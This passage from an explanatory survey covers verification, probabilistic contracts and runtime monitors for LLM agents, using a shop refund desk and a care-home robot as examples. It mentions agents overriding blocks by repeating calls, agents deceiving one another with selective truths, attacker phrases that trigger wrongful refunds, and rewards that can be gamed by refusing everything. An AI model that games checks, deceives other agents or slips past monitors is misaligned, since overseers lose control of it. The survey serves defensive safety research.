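The last promise matters most to the shop, but no gate can enforce it if the policy calls for judgement. Even if the test cases resemble real ones, a thousand tests without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%. The shop can assume the promise holds, but then the proof shows only that all refunds comply with the policy if the policy-checking agent judges every case correctly. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts that include probabilities.

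Test results also go out of date. If the shop switches the policy-checking agent to a newer language model, the gates still enforce the first three promises, but the old tests were run on a model the shop no longer uses. The shop can use the contract to work out which tests to repeat. The payments agent's part of the proof can stay as it is, because it relies on approvals arriving only after lookups, and that promise hasn't changed.

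### Do current systems combine guarantees across agents?

AgentVerify calls its method compositional, but mostly in the sense of combining rules about one system, rather than combining guarantees about several agents into a guarantee about the whole. It has a library of 23 formula templates for memory, tool calls, skills and contact with humans, and it checks the resulting rules on the same system. If one system satisfies each of three rules, it satisfies all three together, and no assumptions about other agents are needed. As Dantas and colleagues point out, dividing rules by subject lets a team change one group without checking the others again.

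AgentVerify's tests provide little evidence on this question either. They used 15 artificial scenarios, each with a safe counterpart, and a single GPT-4-turbo agent with 15 tools. The best version checked runs after they ended and was 86.67% accurate. A simpler method, which checked conditions before and after each action, was 80% accurate. That gap amounts to one scenario out of 15 and was not statistically significant.

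One version of AgentVerify divided the system into parts and used assume-guarantee reasoning to combine partial proofs. It scored significantly worse than the version that checked complete recordings. This leaves the claim of compositional verification without experimental support, but it doesn't show that assume-guarantee reasoning works badly, since 15 scenarios are too few and the parts all belonged to one agent. Dantas and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as high.

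ContrAgent uses contracts with assumptions and guarantees, but each contract covers one agent's tool calls. Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as a direction for future research. They also note that no one has yet demonstrated at scale an approach that verifies the critical parts of a plan and relies on compositional guarantees for the rest.

ZipperGen derives each agent's program from one global workflow. It comes closer to a guarantee for a whole team because its theorem covers all these programs running together. But the theorem covers only coordination, so whether a policy-checking agent is right to approve a refund still depends on the language model.

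## Can guarantees be given as probabilities instead?

No gate can enforce the promise that the policy-checking agent approves only refunds the shop's policy allows, but tests can estimate how often the agent keeps it. A proof can use that estimate through a probabilistic contract, which adds a probability p to the usual assumption and guarantee. In runs where the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with probability at least p. If p is 0.99, the agent can get one decision in a hundred wrong and still satisfy its contract.

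### Adding up the failures of three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026 by Bensalem and colleagues, combines three such contracts into a guarantee for one agent. Its example is a care-home robot that runs on a language model. A caregiver sends the robot to check on the residents of three rooms and bring them water if needed.

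- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours, for example.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is in a situation it was approved for. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

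The guarantee of each layer is the assumption of the next, and the robot counts as safe if all three guarantees hold. Suppose they hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so the layers fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of runs. Even if no two failures ever fall in the same run, at most 6% of runs contain one. In general:

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This gives a probability of at least 0.94, whether or not the failures are independent. The true probability can't be above 0.97, because the weakest layer fails in 3% of runs.

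If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.941. The chain rule of probability gives an exact product without assuming independence. It requires measuring the second layer's success rate only on runs in which the first held, and the third's only on runs in which the first two held.

Another of the paper's bounds is wrong. It starts from the simple bound and adds back the share of runs in which each pair of layers fails together, to correct for double counting. But a run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so the formula counts it as safe. In the paper's example, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.830, but the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. Subtracting the smallest of the three pair rates from the formula's result gives a valid lower bound of 0.810.

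The paper also calculates 0.857 for the same robot using the chain rule. Both calculations are supposed to be exact, so the illustrative inputs must be inconsistent. The example shows how to use the formulas, but it is not evidence of how safe such a robot would be.

### From one turn to a whole session

An agent that is very likely to comply on each turn can still be unlikely to comply throughout a long session. If it complies with probability 0.999 on each of 1,000 independent turns, the probability of a session without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

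Without independence, we can infer very little about sessions from the per-turn figure. All the violations could fall in 0.1% of the sessions, leaving the other 99.9% clean, or every session could contain exactly one. To guarantee that 99% of 1,000-turn sessions are clean without assuming independence, the shop would need a violation rate of at most one in 100,000 turns.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, tries to slow this decay by letting agents recover from minor violations. A contract in this framework has preconditions, rules about the agent's state and actions, and recovery steps. The agent must never break a hard rule, such as a spending limit. It can break a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers in time. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters p, δ and k if:

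- with probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule for the whole session, and
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

In Bhardwaj's example, an agent complies with probability 0.99 on each of 100 steps, so it has a 37% chance of complying throughout. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. This probability still decays exponentially, though more slowly, and with these numbers it falls to 37% after 2,000 steps. Bhardwaj describes the decay as linear, but the linear formula is only a lower bound. Recovery also doesn't undo the violation, which matters more for a payment the agent can't take back than for a rude message, after which it can apologise and stay polite.

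The paper's main theorem is about drift, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an agent's behavior has moved away from its contract. It assumes that drift grows at a rate α, enforcement pulls it back with strength γ, and random noise perturbs it. Average drift then settles at α/γ. This follows from the assumptions, but nothing ensures that a language model satisfies them. The theorem's design rule, γ > α, guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, which is a weak guarantee because 1 is the maximum score.

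Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard rules was 88–100%, and the recovery rate ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the model. Agents with contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This difference is expected because the agents without contracts had no rules to check against.

### When failures coincide

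Correlated failures can help or hurt, depending on how the system uses its components. The table shows how often a system of two components fails if each fails in 5% of cases.

| | Failures are independent | Failures fall on the same cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both components must work | 9.75% | 5% |
| One working component is enough | 0.25% | 5% |

The robot's layers belong in the first row. Bensalem and colleagues note that a shared language model may make several layers fail together, which makes the bounds pessimistic but still valid. Two monitors that look for the same violations belong in the second row. If each misses 5% of violations, 0.25% get past both when their misses are independent, and 5% when they miss the same ones.

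Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how far real agents are from independence. Two agents worked one after the other on 18,000 retail and finance tasks, and ordinary code graded each agent's work. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b, while the second ran on the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or one from another company.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both would fail if independent | Both fail |
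| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When the two agents were copies of the same model, both succeeded on 60% of tasks, although multiplying their success rates predicts only 38%. This is better than predicted for an operator who needs both to succeed. But an operator who relies on one agent to succeed when the other fails would lose 36% of tasks, rather than the 15% predicted by multiplying their failure rates.

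Switching to a different model made the association significantly weaker, but also switching companies did not consistently weaken it further. Even a model from another company was a poor backup, because it failed in 87% of the cases where the first agent failed, compared with 92% for a second copy of the same model.

Some of this overlap may exist because the second agent received the first one's work. But when agents worked without seeing each other's output, a pair running on the same model still both failed on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of the overlap could also come from tasks that are too hard for any model. The agents were small models that failed often and were not acting as monitors, so these percentages may not apply to two strong monitors that rarely miss. They are still a good reason not to assume that monitors fail independently without measuring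 it.

The simple bound avoids that assumption but can be useless. For four components that each work 75% of the time, it guarantees only a success rate of at least zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often groups of components succeed together. A linear program then finds the lowest overall success rate consistent with those measurements. On 717 tasks with four agents, data on single agents and pairs gave a guaranteed rate of 24.6%. Adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%, compared with an observed rate of 53.3%.

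Fitting a standard statistical model of the correlations is riskier. In a simulation designed to mislead such a model, its supposed 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because the extra data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value. If an operator can run the whole team on the same tasks, counting how often the team succeeds is simpler.

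### ProbGuard: estimating danger from the current state

A contract's probability is an average over many runs, but an operator may also want to know how risky the current run has become. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate this from earlier runs, without sampling new continuations from the agent. Their system works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household agent is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe.
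2. A program counts the moves between states in recorded runs. In the paper's example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain.
3. A model checker calculates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up the current state and intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below a threshold.

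At the refund desk, suppose the shop revokes 10% of approvals, and the payments agent pays anyway after 20% of revocations. While an approval stands, the chance of a wrongful payment is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and it rises to 20% once the approval is revoked. If the monitor requires at least a 0.9 probability of avoiding a wrongful payment, it would intervene at the revocation, before any money moved.

A move that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible, so ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation for every move the expert considers possible. If paying and closing the case are the only possible moves after a revocation, and the agent didn't pay after any of 40 revocations, the estimated risk that it pays after the next one is 1/42, or 2.4%.

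ProbGuard also has a statistical guarantee. With enough recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. This takes between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household agents, while a weaker version for self-driving cars takes 185 to 1,016. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to their experimental results, because they used only 30 runs per task or scenario.

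The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. The state "approval revoked" may cover both a payments agent that has read the revocation and one that hasn't, and these have very different risks. More runs would give a better estimate of the average risk, but the monitor still couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The household agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table shows what happened when ProbGuard stopped a run or warned the agent in its prompt.

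| Intervention | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Warnings preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks, but about one run in seven was still unsafe.

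The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that does not run on a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms in the safe test runs and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest of these warnings is too short to be useful, because the check itself takes about a tenth of a second. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold of 0.7, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario at that threshold, so the early warning is weak evidence that it can predict violations.

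In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning the probabilities while the agent works. AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain outcomes. For an agent that repairs software, a model checker can calculate the highest achievable chance of a successful repair. But this figure assumes the agent makes the best choice at every step, so the real agent may do worse. The estimated probabilities also rest on little data early in a deployment. AgentGuard is a prototype, and a developer has to define its states by hand. Koohestani reports no measured improvement in safety and gives no rule for how much data is enough.

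### How many tests does a small probability need?

Suppose the shop wants to show that fewer than one session in 10,000 ends in a wrongful refund. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 29,956, so the shop needs about 30,000 sessions without a failure for 95% confidence. If one session fails, the shop needs about 47,000 in total. A shop with 900 refunds a month would take almost three years to collect 30,000 sessions. Testing with simulated customers is faster, but they may not behave like real ones.

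Testing the parts separately can take even more runs, although dividing a system into parts makes a logical proof easier. The shop could get the same guarantee for three layers from the simple bound by showing that each layer fails in fewer than one run in 30,000. The three results also have to hold together with 95% confidence, so each layer needs about 123,000 runs without a failure.

The runs also have to be independent. If the shop counts 30,000 turns from 300 conversations, and the turns in a conversation tend to go right or wrong together, the evidence may amount to only 300 independent runs. That would support a failure rate below about 1%. Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard statistics don't apply because each step depends on earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. The first reason is good, but the second isn't, since independent rolls of a die also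 give different results. Counting whole conversations instead of turns avoids much of the problem, as long as each conversation starts afresh, the model stays the same, and the cases are a random sample of those the shop will face.

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificates to the models, task mix and arrangement of agents they tested, so a new model needs new tests. A developer who updates the model every few months may never collect 30,000 sessions with one version.

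Attackers cause a different problem because they choose their inputs. Suppose one ordinary message in a million contains a phrase that always produces a wrongful refund. A test with 30,000 messages has a 97% chance of not including that phrase, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models failed to detect 12% of requests outside their assigned domain, and 71% when the requests had been disguised. In the numerical example for the robot, the 10% failure rate for the operational layer excludes such attacks.

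Many teams also check results as they come in and stop testing when the results look good, which makes an ordinary confidence level misleading. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a certificate that remains valid under this practice. Their method tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next run will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly the target. If the chance of success, given everything so far, never exceeds the target, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A team can therefore check after every run and issue the certificate once the gambler has 20 dollars. The proof doesn't require the runs to be independent.

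But the certificate never expires. In one test, it remained in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct because the certificate describes the evidence at the time it was issued, so an operator needs a separate alarm to detect whether the system has become worse since then.

### Does a safe agent need three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that their three layers are structurally necessary because each check needs information that becomes available at a different time. The system must approve the plan before the robot acts, it can judge the surroundings only after observing them, and it can check the robot's movements only while the robot is moving. A design with fewer than three separate checks must therefore leave out a stage or contain all three inside one component.

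The paper is right about the timing, since no inspection of the plan could reveal that Room 15 is in use. But if one program makes all three checks in turn, the paper counts it as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. That makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because the paper would count any working design with fewer layers as having three.

The number three also comes from how the paper divides up safety. The refund desk has no physical movements to control, so it has little use for the functional layer. Its agents also can't decide whether the policy allows a refund before they observe anything, because they first have to look up the order. The paper gives good reasons to make each check when the information it needs is available, and to keep the checks separate so an operator can measure how often each one fails, but it doesn't show that every safe agent needs these three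 layers.

Bensalem and colleagues say their framework covers only single agents. Extending it to several agents is their highest-priority structural change once the single-agent problems are solved. The user layer checks whether a person has authorised a request, but it doesn't check messages from other agents. They propose another layer that would trace every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. At the refund desk, this could stop the front-desk agent from presenting a customer's demand as an order from the manager.

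It would do less against another attack they describe, in which agents use true statements to lead another agent to a false belief. For example, the front-desk agent could truthfully report that a parcel was late and that the customer had complained twice, but omit that the parcel arrived this morning.

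## Can the learned model itself be verified?

A gate limits what a model's tool calls can do, and tests estimate how often the model fails. A proof about the model itself would have to show from its weights (the numbers learned in training) that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output.

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and tries to prove the property that every input in the set produces a permitted output. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all pictures that differ from one photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 in each colour value. An output is permitted if "stop sign" gets the highest score. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that verifiers usually search for an input in the set that produces a forbidden output. If the verifier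 proves that no such input exists, the property holds. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

### Bounds through three neurons

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), contains an example small enough to work by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can take any values from 0 to 1 at each step. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The three neurons are:

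- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + the previous z), where z starts at 0

The question is whether z can exceed 2 after three steps.

Interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Here x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so y₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does y₂. The difference y₁ − y₂ therefore lies between −2 and 1, so z can grow by at most 1 per step. After two steps the upper bound is 2, which proves the claim for step 2. After three steps the bound is 3, and the method is inconclusive.

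In fact, z is always 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁. Otherwise y₁ is 0 and the difference is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither value can be positive. The interval method gets its upper bound of 1 by combining y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, but y₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1. The method does not track that both neurons depend on the same inputs, and the resulting error accumulates in the network's memory at every step.

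The CROWN method loses less precision because it expresses its bounds as linear functions of the original inputs. For a number a between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) never exceeds (a + 1)/2. This gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1/2 − (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂, which is at most 1/2.

| Step | Range of z from intervals | Range of z from linear bounds | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
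| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 |

Linear bounds prove the claim for step 3, but they fail at step 5, when the upper bound reaches 2.5.

To get an exact answer, a verifier can split the problem into cases, as in the argument that z is always 0. Each ReLU is linear within each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. But every neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, and 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

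### A temporal proof about learned agents

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti extend these calculations over time and use them to check LTL formulas. This is the closest work to a temporal proof about learned agents themselves, although the agents are small control networks with memory, not language models. At each step, every agent observes part of the environment, updates its memory and acts. The environment then moves to one of several possible next states, and a proof has to cover all of them. The formulas' atomic propositions are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the pole's angle is at most 6 degrees".

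For a formula with a fixed time horizon, the program first propagates bounds from step to step. If the bounds are too loose, it encodes the networks and the environment exactly, as linear constraints with binary variables, and a solver searches for a violation. The bounds also show that many neurons can have only one sign, so the solver has fewer cases to check.

Checking formulas without a time horizon is undecidable in general, so the program sometimes returns "unknown". To prove that a property is always true, it searches for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the property is true in every state in the set, it is always true. To refute "eventually p", the program searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without p ever being true, since such a run could repeat that loop forever.

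| Task | Agents and their networks | Property | Time horizon | Run time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | One agent with 16 or 32 units, or two layers of 16 | The pole always stays balanced | Unlimited | 2 seconds to a timeout at 10,000 |
| Pendulum | One agent with 10 or 20 units, or two layers of 10 | The pendulum eventually gets close to upright | Unlimited, with a search of up to 20 steps | 32 seconds to a timeout |
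| Lunar Lander | One agent with two layers of 32 | The craft's tilt is below a limit at step t | Up to 10 steps | 396 to 553 seconds for step 10 |
| Simple Spread | Two or four agents, each with two layers of 8 | The first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning | Two nested limits of up to 9 steps each | Grows almost exponentially with the limit |

The strongest result is for the two-layer Cart Pole agent. For each of four angle limits, the program proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever. No amount of testing could establish this for a learned policy, because the claim covers unlimited time. But the theorem is about approximate physics, because the researchers replaced the simulator's trigonometric functions with approximations made of linear pieces. The printed formula also limits the angle in only one direction, so a pole that fell the other way would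 satisfy it. This is probably a misprint, since the Lunar Lander formula limits the angle in both directions.

The 32-unit agent was harder to verify. The program found an invariant for the tightest angle limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser limits, even though a proof for the tight limit also proves the looser ones.

The multi-agent result is much weaker. Every formula for Simple Spread has a time limit, so no theorem in the paper covers several agents over unlimited time. The formulas also cover only where the first agent goes, not whether the agents collide. Hosseini and colleagues report that one of the two properties is true and the other false, but the property printed as true, "reaches a landmark and stays there", implies the one printed as false, so the labels may have been swapped.

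The printed procedure for refuting "eventually" also has a flaw. It reports a loop whenever some state is reachable at two different times, even if two different runs reach it. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 0.5 at each step. The value 0.7 is possible both at the start and after one step, so the procedure would report that the number might never reach 10, although it always does. The accompanying proof uses the correct condition, which is that a single run returns to the same state. The researchers' code may check that condition, but if it doesn't, any refutations in the Pendulum task are unreliable. The Cart Pole proofs aren't affected because they use invariants.

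### How far is this from a language model?

The two-layer Cart Pole agent has roughly 900 weights, while Kimi-K2.6, a current open-weight language model, has about a trillion. Language models also have longer time horizons. Lunar Lander's ten steps take ten passes through the network, whereas a language model makes one pass for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a single long reply can take hundreds. Even in the Lunar Lander task, bound propagation alone settled all the formulas only up to step 2.

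Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they have to consider only one pass. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These results are impressive for an NP-complete problem, but the competing teams vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, so a 94% success rate there is weak evidence of how well verifiers handle networks in general.

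The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images, and some of the verification problems for it allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, have a separate benchmark with two networks of 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which classify small images with about 60% accuracy. The benchmark uses shallow, narrow networks with one standard component replaced because transformers are hard to verify.

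Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers wrong, even if its algorithm is sound. The competition counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

Memory also limits verification, because standard programs need the weights and the bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the stored weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged. Splitting the calculation as well nearly halved peak memory, but it loosened the bounds of a six-layer network by as much as 792, making them useless for most purposes. More processors allow larger networks, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

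Several papers from 2026 address transformers directly. *Vertex-Softmax* and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* aim for tighter bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* addresses inputs of unlimited length, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explores verifying language models through simpler machines.

Another approach is to understand the network first and use that understanding to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of several numbers. A program uses the weights and an explanation of how the network works to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a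 more efficient proof. The main obstacle was what *Compact Proofs* calls "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves small, patternless errors, and a worst-case proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the most harmful way, much as the interval method did with z.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether an explanation found on one input also holds for similar inputs. The experiments used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and sets of five paraphrased sentences. The method could not distinguish two of the model's attention heads (components that pass information between words) when the input set was a simple ball around the original input, but it could when the set was shaped to fit the paraphrases. So the choice of input set can matter as much as the bounds, and for text it isn't obvious how to choose it.

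### Which outputs count as harmful?

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a set of permitted outputs. That set is easy to define for the stop sign, where one score must be higher than the others. Nobody knows how to write a similar condition for "the reply contains no harmful text". Whether text is harmful can depend on who reads it, since the same sentence about a lethal dose may help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone else cause one.

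A developer could train a second network to label harmful replies and try to prove that the chatbot never produces a reply with that label. But as with the proposition *manipulative*, the proof would not rule out harmful replies that the second network fails to label.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest to verifying a safety property of text. One of its tasks is recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The benchmark's designers paraphrase a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

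A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. If a user words the question in a new way and the resulting list of numbers falls outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. Such a network could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger model, as its designers suggest.

For some requirements, the permitted outputs are easy to define. At the refund desk, one such requirement could be "the payments agent never begins a refund call unless an approval has arrived". Verifying that the model meets it is hard because of the number of inputs, which include every possible conversation without an approval. A gate can enforce the same rule without any analysis of the weights.

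### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a paper first posted in March, argues that better technology won't remove these limits. It says that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

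The argument assumes that the class of systems is expressive enough to contain complicated networks, and that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole range of inputs, so that no finite set of tests can determine whether a system is aligned.

The first theorem is that no sound and complete verification procedure can be tractable. For ordinary networks, this follows from the NP-completeness of verification if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. For idealised transformers that can run any program, verification is undecidable. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have fixed context windows and limited precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

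This theorem rules out a fast procedure that works for every network, but proofs about particular networks are still possible, and verifiers in the competition produced almost 2,000 of them.

By the second theorem, a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, because it can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except between those values, so a tester who tries no number in that gap can't tell them apart. A verifier with access to the parameters can read the threshold directly.

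The proof therefore applies only to procedures that use a system's answers and not its weights. A shop that rents a model from a commercial provider is limited to such procedures, but the provider is not. Bound propagation uses the weights, and the calculation for z covered infinitely many inputs in a few lines of arithmetic. So for a verifier with the weights, the trilemma depends only on the first theorem.

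Agarwal also tested interval bounds on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The output was supposed to be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but were inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Loose intervals, which don't depend on the number of tests, better explain this result, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the second theorem. The network was also correct on only 95% of the points in a test grid, so the property may be false in part of the square, in which case no sound verifier could have proved it for the whole square.

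Giving up any one of the three properties leaves something useful:

- **Without completeness**, a verifier can quickly prove some true properties and answer "unknown" for the rest. This is what interval and linear bounds do.
- **Without tractability**, a verifier can settle every case for a small network and a bounded set of inputs, but it may take exponential time.
- **Without soundness**, a developer can rely on tests, which sometimes pass a system that they should have failed.

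Developers can also choose networks that are easier to verify. One competition benchmark uses two-level lattice networks, whose structure allows fast verification algorithms. Another uses networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove, which lowers their accuracy. One such network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A company seems unlikely to accept a similar loss in a general-purpose language model, but it might in a small component that makes one critical decision.

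### Training on a formula

A developer can train a language model to follow a formula more often, even if nobody can prove that the model follows it. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) notes that a program can construct the reward for a task from a formal specification. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools.

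An AgentLTL procedure is a list of weighted rules about which tools the agent calls, in what order, how often, and with what values. The compliance score is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. An agent that satisfies half the rules therefore gets a higher reward than one that satisfies none, so training can reinforce partial compliance.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks with simple arithmetic tools. A typical task is to fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. Half the reward was for compliance, a quarter for a correct final answer, and a quarter for similarity to a reference solution.

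| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 tasks with patterns absent from training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark of 360 harder tasks | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

These are large gains, and the first two rows suggest the model learned more than particular sequences of tool names. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the trained model stopped repeating calls without making progress. It still got 0% correct on one of the twelve task types, which combines nested loops with branching.

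It is less clear how much of the gain came from the formulas. Elkoussy and Perez compared the original model with one trained on all three parts of the reward, two of which involve no temporal logic. A model trained only on correct answers and reference solutions might have improved almost as much. They also generated the rules from the reference solutions, so the compliance score partly measures similarity to those solutions.

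A compliance score of 0.803 means the model still violated about a fifth of the rules by weight. Even a perfect score on all 39 tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. Training makes violations less likely, but it doesn't check every input, and the trained model can still assign some probability to a forbidden call. So a higher score is evidence about behaviour on tasks like those in the test, but it doesn't prove that the model will always comply.

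An agent can also score well despite committing the violation that matters most. In one task, the rules have a total weight of 46.5, so an agent that breaks a single rule of weight 3 still scores 0.94. At the refund desk, an agent that paid without an approval but did everything else correctly could get a similar score, and training would treat that as a very good attempt.

A model may also find an easy way to satisfy a rule. In a separate experiment without training, Elkoussy and Perez used the rule that every file name, identifier or number in an answer must appear in the output of some tool. An answer that contains none of these satisfies the rule automatically. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers satisfied the rule, but most of the increase came from refusals. Training on that rule alone could teach a model to refuse everything.

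AgentLTL can also check calls before they run. In its gentler setting, it blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it. With this setting, average compliance rose for five of seven models and fell slightly for the other two, both of which already scored well. Because the agent can override the block, the setting doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow any rule. If the shop instead blocked every violating call, even when repeated, training would still help because the shop would have to block fewer calls.

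## What if the proof's picture of the world is wrong?

A gate that blocks every violating call still depends on other programs for its facts about the shop. Suppose the payments gate allows a refund only if the amount is within the shop's limit, which the gate gets from a policy service. To answer quickly, the service keeps a copy of the limit and updates it at five minutes to every hour. At noon, the shop lowers the limit from $50 to $20.

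| Time | Limit in force | Limit the service returns | Proposed refund | Gate's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11:56 | 50 | 50 | 40 | allow |
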